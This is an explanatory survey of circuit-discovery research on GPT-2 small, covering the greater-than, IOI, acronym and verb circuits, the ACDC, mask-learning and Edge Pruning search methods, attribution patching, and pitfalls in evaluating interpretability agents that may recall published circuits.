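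Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. They filled the template with 120 nouns for things that last a while, such as "dynasty" and "pilgrimage", and with start years from the 12th to the 18th century. They left out every year that forms a single token. The tokenizer splits 1732 into "17" and "32" but keeps 1700 whole, so the token "17" followed by "00" would never have appeared in training.

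With dozens of right answers, there is no single pair of logits to subtract. Hanna and colleagues used a difference in probability instead:

probability difference = Σ p_y over years y > YY − Σ p_y over years y ≤ YY

Here YY is the last two digits of the start year and p_y is the probability of the two-digit year y. The measure ranges from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts. A model that always answered "99" would also score well, so they added a second measure, p_(YY+1) − p_(YY−1), which is high only if the probabilities rise sharply at the start year. GPT-2 small scored 6.0% on it. Zhang and Nanda's objection to probability, that it can't fall below zero, applies less here because this difference can be negative.

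The corrupted prompt changes the start year to end in 01. The sentence still needs a later year, but almost every year in the century is later than 1701. A component that normally raises the probability of years after 1732 will now also raise that of 1702 to 1732, which are wrong for the original sentence. The corruption therefore disrupts the comparison between years without affecting whatever makes the model predict a year.

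Hanna and colleagues then used path patching, as in the IOI work, but treated the MLPs as nodes. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects on the logits. Working backwards, they found that the later MLPs relied heavily on the earlier ones. MLP 9 also relied on head 9.1, and MLP 8 relied on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. The resulting circuit has seven heads and four MLPs.

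The heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence by attending from the last position to the "32". Hanna and colleagues multiplied the heads' outputs by the unembedding matrix, a technique called the logit lens, and found that the start year scored higher than any other token in the vocabulary. On their own, the heads would therefore push the model to give 1732 as the end year too. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are also induction heads in the IOI circuit, and induction would have this effect here, because "32" followed the earlier "17".

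The MLPs use this copy of the start year to favour later years. Under the logit lens, MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years after the start year, while MLP 11 raises those of roughly the next 50 years, which would limit the length of the event. MLP 8 acts mainly through later MLPs. Corrupting those paths lowered performance by 39%, compared with 14% for its direct path to the logits. MLP 10 acts mainly through its direct path, where corruption lowered performance by 56%, compared with 16% for its paths through later MLPs.

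To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues ran the real prompt through only the circuit's paths and the 01 prompt through everything else. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the full model's. When they instead corrupted only the circuit, the difference fell to −36.6%. These results are strong evidence that the circuit is both sufficient and necessary, but they don't show that every edge in it is needed, and later tests found that some weren't.

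### How the MLPs make the comparison

MLP 10 has 3,072 neurons, and most of them have almost no effect on the task. Each neuron writes a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Its contribution to the logit of year y, when the start year is YY, is therefore a product:

contribution = a(YY) × u(y)

A neuron's activation a depends on the prompt, but the weights fix u, its profile across the possible answers. Changing the start year can scale or flip u, but can't move a step in u from 32 to 57. So no single neuron can compute greater-than, although a sum of many products of a and u can. The ten most important neurons in MLP 10 add up to a rough version of the right pattern, and the top 100 or 200 give a sharper one.

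How the neurons receive the year is less clear. When Hanna and colleagues plotted the input to the MLPs in two dimensions, the points fell in order of start year, like a number line that could be used to compare years. However, they could not show that the model depends on this ordering. Removing those dimensions made little difference, and erasing all the information about the year that a linear method could extract from the heads' output lowered the probability difference only to 64.7%. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* later found learned features that favour larger years, though some did so largely regardless of the start year.

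The circuit also works on other prompts. It recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on sentences in which something "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on price ranges. It recovered only 67.8% on a list of increasing years, but Hanna and colleagues raised this to 90.3% by adding MLP 7 and two more heads.

GPT-2 small also uses the greater-than circuit in some sentences where it gives the wrong answer. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model still favours years after 32. Yet on "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would help, the model relies on other components and predicts 32. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general arithmetic, and say the MLPs could be working as a lookup table. The name "greater-than" may therefore overstate what the circuit does, since it raises the probability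 of later numbers in contexts that resemble a range, whether or not those numbers are correct.

MLPs aren't always needed to produce an answer that is missing from the prompt. Gould, Ho and colleagues, in *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, studied prompts such as "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" and found that two attention heads could do most of the computation needed to answer.

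### Shared heads in two tasks

If GPT-2 used separate components for every task, a full catalogue of its circuits would be no easier to understand than the model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for shared components by comparing IOI with a task about coloured objects. The prompt describes three objects, say a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. A worked example with different objects comes first, to show that the answer should be a colour.

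GPT-2 small does badly at this, so they used GPT-2 medium, the next size up. They first repeated the IOI analysis on it and found the same classes of head, with one difference. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small attend to both names. GPT-2 medium has only one, head 19.1, which was the most important head for the task. It attends only to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit.

Merullo and colleagues then used the same method to trace the circuit for the colour task. Early heads detect that "pencil" in the question repeats an earlier word. Three "content gatherer" heads, 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, carry information about the question to the last position, and mover heads copy a colour from the description. When they stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give. When they did the same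 to random heads from those layers, accuracy was 49.9%.

Of the 32 heads that appear in either the IOI circuit or the colour-task circuit, 25 (78%) appear in both. Four appear only in the IOI circuit (three S-inhibition heads and the negative mover), and three appear only in the colour-task circuit (the content gatherers). The percentage depends on the cutoff for including a head. Merullo and colleagues counted the top 2% of heads at each stage of the search, and they acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap.

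A shared list of heads doesn't prove a shared mechanism, so Merullo and colleagues also intervened on the four heads that appeared only in the IOI circuit. In the colour task, the S-inhibition heads do attend to colour words, but they spread their attention over right and wrong answers alike, so their signal is of no use. Merullo and colleagues forced these three heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, with half of each head's attention on each:

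| Heads altered | Accuracy on the colour task |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Three S-inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The change introduced no new mistakes, but it can't be used to improve the model, because the experimenters had to know the right answer to pick out the wrong ones. The gain from the negative mover is unsurprising, as that head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The better evidence comes from the mover heads, which the experimenters hadn't altered. After the intervention on the S-inhibition heads, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The link from S-inhibition heads to movers, which Wang and colleagues found with names, therefore also works with colours, although the model doesn't use it well there by default.

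Circuits for different tasks do not always reuse the same components. Merullo and colleagues say that the greater-than circuit looks fundamentally different from the IOI circuit and has essentially no heads in common with it. This is slightly overstated, since heads 5.5 and 6.9 are on both published lists, but nothing in the IOI circuit corresponds to the greater-than circuit's four MLPs.

### Acronyms, pronouns and verbs

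García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, studied prompts like "The Chief Executive Officer (", which GPT-2 small should complete with "CEO". To rule out memorisation, they generated 800 acronyms from random nouns, such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (WVZ)", choosing nouns whose capital letter is a token by itself. On average, the logit of the right letter was 2.22 higher than that of the highest-scoring wrong capital.

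The search used three corruptions, which replaced the word whose initial comes next, the words before it, or the letters already written. The first had the largest effect and revealed four "letter mover" heads, 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4, which attend to the capital letter of the current word and copy it. The other two showed that the model tracks which word it has reached mainly from the last letter it wrote, and to a lesser extent from the previous word.

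The first letter has no letter before it to serve as a guide. Swapping the position vectors of the first and third capitals barely changed where head 8.11 attended. Its attention did change when the swap was instead applied to how much certain earlier heads attended from those capitals to the start of the text. The share of attention going to the start tends to shrink later in a text, where there are more tokens to attend to, so it can serve as a rough measure of position.

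The full circuit has eight heads. When García-Carrasco and colleagues replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over the dataset, the circuit matched the whole model's logit difference. As with IOI, the averages supplied the information that the prompts have in common, so the eight heads only had to supply the information about which letter to predict.

Five of the eight heads (2.2, 4.11, 5.8, 9.9 and 10.10) are also among the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, compared with the one or two expected by chance. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the previous token in both tasks, and 9.9 copies the answer in both. This overlap comes from comparing published lists, not from an experiment like Merullo and colleagues', but it suggests that GPT-2 small also reuses heads involved in copying.

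The evidence for the pronoun circuit is more preliminary. Mathwin, Corlouer and colleagues found it at a 2023 hackathon, partly by automated search. The prompts were tag questions such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which calls for "he". The circuit kept 65% of the model's performance with 5% of its head-position pairs. The corrupted prompts replaced the name with "That person", which removes both the gender and the name, so some of the circuit may only detect that there is a name to refer to. Nanda, who judged the event, would have preferred a name of the opposite gender. He also thought the 5% made the circuit sound smaller than it is, because most positions in a sentence don't matter to the task. The same caution applies to the 1.1% that Wang and colleagues gave for IOI.

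*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) ranked heads by their effect under patching and added them one at a time, keeping those that improved accuracy. On the simplest prompts, where "Alice" should be followed by "walks" and not "walk", 12 heads reached an accuracy of 0.65, close to the full model's 0.70. But guessing would score 0.50, so the full model barely shows the behaviour the circuit is meant to explain.

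Harder prompts revealed more of the circuit's limitations. With plural subjects, Africa's search expanded it to 23 heads, but it scored 0.53 against the model's 0.88. With negation, 29 heads scored 0.53 against 0.91. On prompts that combined all the complications, the circuit needed 125 of the model's 144 heads to score 0.80 against 1.00, which is too many for it to explain much.

Africa cautions against reading much into the poor scores, because a search that adds one head at a time can miss heads that only help together, and the study left out the MLPs. The prompts are also a problem, since one condition counts "walks" as right and "walked" as wrong after "Surprisingly, Alice", although both are good English. The scores therefore don't establish that grammar is spread across the whole model.

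### The kinds of task that have circuits

These circuits' scores are hard to compare because each study used its own metric and ablation. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) provides a common scale for GPT-2 small. For each task, the last column of the table gives the number of edges in the smallest circuit that an automated search found with a faithfulness of at least 0.9, based on KL divergence. The full model has about 32,000 edges.

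| Task | Published circuit | Published score | Edges needed in Khadka's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 26 heads | 87% of logit difference | 211 |
| Greater-than | 7 heads, 4 MLPs | 89.5% of probability difference | 84 |
| Acronyms | 8 heads | About 100% of logit difference | 103 |
| Gendered pronouns | 5% of head-position pairs | 65% of performance | 67 |
| Verbs (simplest prompts) | 12 heads | Accuracy 0.65, model 0.70 | 163 |

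The figure for verbs comes from different prompts, such as "The author near the cars", which should be followed by "is". All five circuits take up less than 1% of the edges, but this doesn't establish that GPT-2 is made of small circuits.

Researchers chose these tasks partly because the method works on them. According to Hanna and colleagues, it requires a clearly delimited set of right and wrong answers, a result from a single pass through the model, and prompts that put as much probability as possible on those answers. Each prompt also needs a corrupted version that differs by only a token or two. Ordinary web text rarely meets these conditions, because many different words could come next and there is usually no specific wrong answer whose logit one could subtract. Templates make the task easier still, since they fix the sentence's grammar and length, so the circuit has to determine only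 one choice.

Circuits for some other behaviours have been harder to find. Khadka tried recall of capital cities, but the search that produced the figures in the table did not score above 0.72 at any setting. Khadka also had to leave out induction, because finding a faithful circuit required about 16,000 candidate edges, half of those in the model. The method used to rank the edges may be partly responsible. Induction heads are among the best-understood components in any language model, but knowing what they do has not led to a small circuit for induction in GPT-2 small.

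## Searching for a circuit edge by edge or with learned masks

Khadka's edge counts for five GPT-2 tasks come from ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced this algorithm to automate the repeated patching in earlier circuit studies. Researchers still have to choose the prompts, metric and nodes beforehand, and work out afterwards what the heads left in the circuit do.

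### How ACDC works

ACDC starts with the whole computational graph and tries to delete each edge in turn:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every component's output.
2. Let H, the current subgraph, be the full graph G, and list its nodes from the output back to the input.
3. Take the next node on the list. For each edge into it, substitute the stored corrupted value and run the model on the clean prompts.
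4. Compute D(G ‖ H without the edge) − D(G ‖ H), where D is the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the subgraph's, averaged over the prompts. If the result is less than a threshold τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no nodes remain.

Step 4 compares each new subgraph with the previous one, so τ limits the error added by each deletion but not the total error. Thousands of deletions that each add slightly less than τ could produce a circuit whose predictions are far from the model's.

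The result can also depend on the order in which ACDC tests the edges, because it never restores an edge after deleting it. Suppose that edges A, B and C all run into the same node. A and B each carry half of the information the node needs, and C carries all of it. These divergences from the full model are invented for illustration:

| Edges kept | KL divergence (invented) |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0 |
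| B and C | 0.02 |
| A and C | 0.02 |
| A and B | 0.03 |
| C only | 0.05 |
| A only, or B only | 0.60 |
| None | 1.00 |

If τ is 0.1 and ACDC tests A first, it deletes A because the divergence rises by only 0.02. It then deletes B, which adds 0.03, but keeps C because deleting it would add 0.95. The circuit is C alone. If ACDC tests C first, it deletes C, which adds 0.03. Deleting either A or B would now add 0.57, so it keeps both. The two circuits have no edge in common, and neither shows that the model has two ways to get the information.

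Conmy and colleagues found the same problem in a toy transformer whose MLP needed a signal from only one of two heads. ACDC deleted the edge it tested first and kept the other. By default, it tests edges from later layers first and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads first. On an induction task in a two-layer model, Conmy and colleagues got better results by starting with the lower-numbered heads.

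### What ACDC found in GPT-2 small

On 100 greater-than prompts, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had traced by hand, and they covered all five types of component in it. Conmy and colleagues' edge-by-edge version of that circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC found about a quarter of them.

That run used the probability difference instead of KL divergence, and its success depended on a well-chosen threshold. Conmy and colleagues also tried a range of thresholds and scored how well ACDC separated the handmade circuit's edges from all the others, with 1 as a perfect score. ACDC scored 0.461 with the probability difference and 0.853 with KL divergence.

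On IOI, with 50 prompts from a single template and a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all of them in Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit. It missed the rest, including both negative name movers. The paper's appendices are inconsistent about whether the nine include previous-token heads. Lowering the threshold to 0.00398 produced a 443-edge circuit that included the negative name movers, along with heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

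When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference as the metric, no threshold recovered the negative name movers. Deleting these heads raises the logit difference, so an algorithm that favours high values tends to remove them. This metric can also produce a circuit that does the task better than the full model. Some IOI subgraphs reached logit differences above 15, while GPT-2 small averages about 3.6. Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence as the least flawed metric they tried.

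The nine-head run took only 8 minutes on one A100 GPU, partly because it treated each head as a single node and did not separate the inputs to its query, key and value. Testing each edge requires another run of the model, so the compute needed grows in proportion to the number of edges, which grows roughly with the square of the number of components. ACDC can save some work by skipping the inputs of any component that has lost all its outgoing edges, which is presumably why Khadka's searches took between 3,401 and 19,940 runs instead of 32,000. But CodeLlama-13B, about 100 times the size of GPT-2 small, has 3.88 million edges.

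### Learning a mask

Researchers can attach a number called a mask to every part of a model, where 1 keeps the part and 0 removes it, and adjust all the masks together by gradient descent instead of testing parts one at a time. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) used this method, called subnetwork probing, to study what linguistic information the language model BERT contains. It searched for a subset of BERT's own weights that could do a task with the other weights set to zero and only a simple classifier on top. The usual approach was to train a small extra network on BERT's activations, but that network might learn the task on its own.

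A mask that can only be 0 or 1 has no gradient. Cao and colleagues therefore made each mask z a random number between 0 and 1, controlled by an adjustable parameter θ:

u = a random number between 0 and 1

s = σ((log(u / (1 − u)) + θ) / β)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant β determines how strongly s clusters near the two ends. The last line stretches s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and clips whatever falls outside 0 and 1. As a result, z is often exactly 0 or exactly 1, but between those limits it changes smoothly with θ, so gradient descent can adjust θ. The probability that z is above zero is σ(θ + β log 11), which also changes smoothly and can serve as a penalty on the parts kept:

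loss = task loss with the masks applied + λ × average probability that a mask is above zero

A larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork. After training, the experimenter rounds every mask to 0 or 1.

Subnetwork probing is flexible enough that it might build a solution the original model never used. To check for this, Cao and colleagues applied it to a copy of BERT with randomly reset weights. On recognising names of people, places and organisations, subnetwork probing scored 87.9 with the real BERT and 30.8 with the reset copy, while the extra network scored 84.8 and 53.3. Subnetwork probing was therefore better at finding information in the trained model and worse at learning the task from nothing.

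To compare the method with ACDC, Conmy and colleagues removed the classifier, used KL divergence from the full model as the task loss, and put the masks on heads and MLPs. A mask of 0.3 now meant mixing 30% clean activation with 70% corrupted activation. This version scored 0.823 on IOI and 0.806 on greater-than for separating published edges from others, slightly below ACDC's 0.869 and 0.853. Masks on components can't select individual connections, so keeping two heads means keeping every edge between them.

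Conmy and colleagues repeated the reset test on their two-layer induction model, shuffling its weights so that it could no longer do induction. Subnetwork probing still found subgraphs that partly reproduced the original model's predictions, especially when it replaced activations with zeros. Conmy and colleagues took this as evidence that subnetwork probing is somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits that don't exist.

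### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the masks on edges. Their aim was to find the circuit C that minimises the average divergence D(G ‖ C) while leaving out at least a chosen share of the model's edges. During training, component i receives

input to i = Σ_j (z_ji y_j + (1 − z_ji) ỹ_j)

where y_j is the output of an earlier component j, ỹ_j is its output on the corrupted prompt, and z_ji is the mask on the edge between them. The masks are random variables of the same kind as in subnetwork probing. Because each component now receives its own mixture, the program has to store all the earlier outputs separately, where an ordinary model keeps only their running sum. This uses much more memory.

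Bhaskar and colleagues controlled the number of edges by adding λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)² to the loss, where s is the share of edges removed so far and t is a target that rises during training. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to reduce the loss, while gradient ascent adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to increase it, so the penalty grows for as long as the circuit misses the target. A second set of masks can switch off all of a component's outgoing edges at once. Without these masks, it was hard to remove enough edges during training.

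They tested the method on IOI prompts from 30 templates. Earlier studies had usually scored a circuit on the prompts used to find it, but Bhaskar and colleagues kept 36,084 separate prompts for testing. With about 96.6% of the edges removed, the results on one H100 GPU were:

| Prompts used in the search | ACDC: KL divergence | ACDC: time | Edge Pruning: KL divergence | Edge Pruning: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
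| 200 | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | 0.25 | 46 minutes |
| 400 | 0.88 | 11.3 hours | 0.22 | 49 minutes |
| 100,000 | Too slow to run | – | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

ACDC's running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of prompts because it tests each edge on all of them. Edge Pruning trains for a fixed 3,000 steps of 32 prompts each, so a larger set of prompts adds variety but takes little extra time. Estimating every edge's importance from gradients took only 21 seconds on 200 prompts, but the resulting circuit had a divergence of 3.47.

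Bhaskar and colleagues also report that Edge Pruning matched ACDC's faithfulness on IOI with 2.65 times fewer edges, about 400 instead of 1,050. But the two circuits were probably about equally poor. ACDC's circuits with about 1,050 edges had a divergence near 0.9, which is worse than the 0.69 that Bhaskar and colleagues give for choosing between the two names at random. The table's comparison of circuits of equal size is better evidence for Edge Pruning. The method's advantage was much smaller on gendered pronouns and on IOI prompts from a single template.

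Starting from different random masks can lead to different circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning 12 times on each of three tasks. The circuits for each task were nearly identical in size and faithfulness, but two circuits for the same task typically shared only 50–70% of their edges. They suggest that some components may be vital and others redundant. An edge that appears in all 12 circuits therefore has better support than one that appears in only one.

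### Searching for paths and learning to prune

The measured effect of a single edge combines all the routes from that edge to the output. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the effect of one whole path from the input to the logits. It removes the first component's contribution to the second, calculates how the second component's output changes, and passes only that change to the next component on the path.

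GPT-2 has far too many paths to test individually, so the search builds them backwards from the logits and drops any partial path whose effect is below a threshold. On IOI it recovered 97.5% of the published circuit's nodes but only 47.6% of its edges. The search assumes that a complete path never has a larger effect than the partial path it extends. This assumption could fail when several paths share a segment and their effects cancel out.

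All these searches start afresh for every behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka used reinforcement learning to train one pruning policy on twelve GPT-2 behaviours: four variants each of IOI, greater-than and docstring completion, which means predicting the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. A gradient-based ranking first reduces the graph to 3,000 candidate edges. At each step, the policy can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all of one component's remaining outgoing edges, or stop. The reward for a cut is the resulting change in

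w(1 − k/3000) − λ max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left, f is the circuit's faithfulness and τ is now a target for faithfulness. The first term rewards smaller circuits. The second is a heavy penalty that applies only when faithfulness falls below the target.

Khadka then froze the policy and applied it to seven new behaviours. For gendered pronouns, the policy found a circuit of 628 edges with a faithfulness of 0.997, and a little more training on that task reduced the circuit to 390 edges. ACDC's circuit had only 67 edges, with a faithfulness of 0.94. On IOI, one of the training tasks, the policy ran the model 2,528 times, compared with 11,918 for ACDC, but it kept 1,123 edges, compared with ACDC's 211.

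The evidence that the policy learned something general comes from comparing it with policies trained from scratch on each new behaviour. After 200 rounds of training, the new policies still found circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times as large as those the pretrained policy found after 80 rounds. However, the original training took about 600,000 runs of GPT-2. ACDC averaged about 8,300 runs per behaviour across the ten behaviours in Khadka's comparison, so the frozen policy would have to be used on roughly a hundred behaviours before it required fewer runs overall, and Khadka does not claim that it reduces total compute.

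### Choosing a search method

ACDC is a sensible first choice for studying one behaviour in GPT-2 small with a few dozen closely matched prompts. It takes minutes or hours, an experimenter can check each deletion, and it found the smallest circuit for nine of the ten behaviours in Khadka's comparison. It's worth running ACDC with several thresholds and in more than one order, since either can change the circuit.

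Edge Pruning is better suited to varied prompts, if there is enough GPU memory and time to repeat the search from several starting points. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest narrowing the search first with a quick gradient estimate. Subnetwork probing makes sense for finding which heads and MLPs matter, and path search for finding which route the information takes. A learned policy like Khadka's would suit someone who plans to study many behaviours in the same model and can accept larger circuits.

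Most of these methods need a corrupted version of every prompt, which can be hard to write for ordinary text. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a software library for circuit research, includes a learned-mask method, IBCircuit, that needs only clean prompts. Seth and colleagues warn that changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods. When Conmy and colleagues used zeros instead of corrupted activations, ACDC's score for recovering the published IOI edges fell from 0.869 to 0.539, only slightly above subnetwork probing's 0.486.

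### Agents that may already know the answer

Language-model agents can now design and run interpretability experiments. In the two main tests on circuits, the agent received a circuit that people had already found and had to explain its components, so these tests don't show whether an agent could find the circuit itself.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built their agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025. The agent could inspect attention patterns, apply the logit lens and patch activations, using prompts it wrote itself, and it averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. GPT-5 judged whether its explanations matched the published ones. They matched fairly well across six circuits, four of them from GPT-2 models. But Claude did about as well when it explained a fixed set of results in one pass, without choosing any experiments.

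Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without any experiments. It correctly listed the three name movers and four S-inhibition heads by number and described what they do. It made a few mistakes, such as including heads 1.4 and 2.2 among the duplicate-token heads. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the circuit. An agent that appears to rediscover the IOI circuit may therefore be recalling it from a paper in its training data.

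Such recall is easy to miss. While analysing the heads, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the published terms. It also got some roles wrong, even though it could list them when asked. Imperfect answers therefore don't prove that an agent relied on its experiments.

Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled versions to test how much the experiments mattered. Accuracy on IOI fell substantially once the scrambled share exceeded 70%, so memory alone can't explain Claude's performance. Below that level accuracy barely changed, which could mean either that Claude was relying on memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

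Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that doesn't require a published human explanation for comparison. If an agent groups two heads together, swapping their weights should have little effect on the model's predictions. However, a grouping the agent recited from the IOI paper would pass as easily as one it had worked out.

A more direct solution is to use circuits that no model could have read about. Khan, Kohli and colleagues tested agents on 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, and left out IOI because agents might recall its circuit (*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, 2026). The best agent at classifying components assigned 79% of them to the right one of five broad roles, and the best at identifying the overall task got 83% right. Stronger models usually started with reasonable hypotheses but then planned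 incomplete tests, wrote code that failed or left questions unresolved. Newer models may well do better, but they have probably also seen more of the circuit literature in training.

ACDC and mask training have no memory of published papers, but the people who choose their settings may know the published answer. For instance, Conmy and colleagues recommended KL divergence partly because it recovered known circuits, although overlap with a published circuit is a doubtful measure of success. The most sensible use of agents at present is to explain newly found circuits, because there is no published account for them to repeat and a researcher can rerun the experiments behind each claim.

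## Estimating each edge's importance with gradients

ACDC needs another run of the model for every edge it tests. Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching, which uses two ordinary runs of the model and one gradient calculation to estimate the effect of patching each edge. It can score GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges in seconds. Much of the later work on the method concerns when these estimates are wrong and how to correct them.

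### From patching to a gradient

Let a be a component's output on the clean prompt and a′ its output on the corrupted one. Let M(a) be the metric, such as the logit difference, as a function of that output while everything else about the prompt stays clean. Activation patching measures

effect = M(a′) − M(a)

and needs a new run for each component. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the new run with a straight line that has the metric's slope at a:

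M(a′) ≈ M(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

The gradient ∇M(a) lists how fast the metric changes with each of the 768 numbers in the output. Suppose the output had only two numbers, which changed from (2, 5) to (1, 5), and the gradient was (0.5, 4). The estimated effect would be −1 × 0.5 + 0 × 4 = −0.5. The metric is much more sensitive to the second number, but that number is the same on both prompts, so it contributes nothing.

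Running the model once on each prompt gives a and a′ for every component. A backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, then works back from the metric to the input, computing each component's gradient along the way.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to edges and called the method edge attribution patching, or EAP. The score of the edge from component u to component v is

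score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v M

where z_u and z′_u are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇_v M is the gradient with respect to v's input. That input is a sum of earlier outputs, so a small change to any of them affects v exactly as the same change to the sum would. All the edges into v therefore share one gradient, and each edge costs only one more dot product.

To build a circuit, Syed and colleagues averaged each edge's score over many pairs of prompts and kept the k edges whose averages had the largest absolute values. Ignoring the sign matters in IOI because edges from the name movers and the negative name movers have scores of opposite sign. In their test, EAP separated the edges of published circuits from other edges better than ACDC on two of three tasks, while ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third.

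EAP's scores for individual edges were less impressive. On IOI, edges from the name movers and negative name movers stood out, but the scores of edges from the previous-token, duplicate-token, induction and S-inhibition heads centred on zero. In a small model that completes Python docstrings, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the effects measured by exact patching.

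### When the gradient is zero

Suppose the metric equals an activation until the activation reaches 1, and stays at 1 beyond that. The activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching in the corrupted activation lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the true effect has a size of 1. But the metric's gradient at 3 is 0, so attribution patching gives the component a score of 0.

Taking the gradient at several points between the two values avoids this. Six evenly spaced midpoints lie at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25, 1.75, 2.25 and 2.75. The gradient is 1 at the lowest two and 0 at the other four, so it averages 2/6, and the estimate is 3 × 2/6 = 1. Other choices of points give different answers:

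| Where the gradient is taken | Average gradient | Estimated size of effect (true size: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean value only | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted value only | 1 | 3 |
| Both ends | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3 | 1/5 | 0.6 |
| Six midpoints | 2/6 | 1 |

This averaging is called integrated gradients, and researchers first used it to score the inputs of image classifiers and other networks. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined it with EAP as EAP-IG:

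score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_k ∇_v M at blend k, for k from 1 to m

Blend k mixes the two prompts' token vectors, taking a fraction k/m from the clean prompt and the rest from the corrupted one. The experiments used m = 5, which gives the spacing in the fourth row of the table. Because the method blends the prompts rather than each activation separately, five forward and backward passes are enough to estimate the importance of every edge. However, activations inside the model may not move in a straight line between their clean and corrupted values. A variant that blends the activations directly has to repeat the passes for each layer.

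EAP-IG also works when the metric is KL divergence. On the clean prompt, the model's divergence from itself is zero, which is the minimum, so every gradient is zero and EAP gives every edge a score of zero. EAP-IG can still score the edges because the gradients on the blended prompts are not zero.

### Six tasks on GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching of every edge on six tasks. They also changed how they build a circuit from the scores, because keeping the top k edges can leave useless heads that get no input from the rest of the circuit or have nowhere to send their output. They start at the logits and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit, then remove any node left without an input.

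They measured each circuit's faithfulness on a scale where 0 is the model's performance on corrupted prompts and 1 is its performance on clean ones:

| Task | Example | Faithfulness of the circuits |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | "John gave a bottle of milk to" → "Mary" | EAP and EAP-IG level off at about 0.6; exact patching soon passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" → "she" | EAP and EAP-IG pass 0.8, but trail exact patching at up to 500 edges |
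| Greater-than | "from the year 1741 to the year 17" → above 41 | EAP-IG is about 0.1 higher than EAP in small circuits |
| Countries | "Tirana, the capital of" → "Albania" | EAP-IG is at least 0.2 higher than EAP at every size |
| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | EAP fails completely below 1,000 edges; EAP-IG does not |
| Categories | "diamonds, and other" → "gems" | At 2,000 edges, EAP is about halfway; EAP-IG with KL divergence is fully faithful |

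EAP failed on verb agreement largely because, unlike every other method, it did not give a high score to the edge from the token embeddings to MLP 0, which is essential to the task. Many of the heads EAP chose had no input and dropped out of the circuit, and when it selected 100 or 200 edges, the circuit was left empty.

EAP-IG's estimates are closer than EAP's to the true effects by some measures but not others. Its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with those from exact patching on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. However, EAP-IG's average error was not consistently smaller, and EAP's ranking of all edges was closer to the exact one. EAP-IG's ranking was closer among roughly the top 50 edges. Most edges have little effect on a task, so a method can rank thousands of them badly and still find a good circuit.

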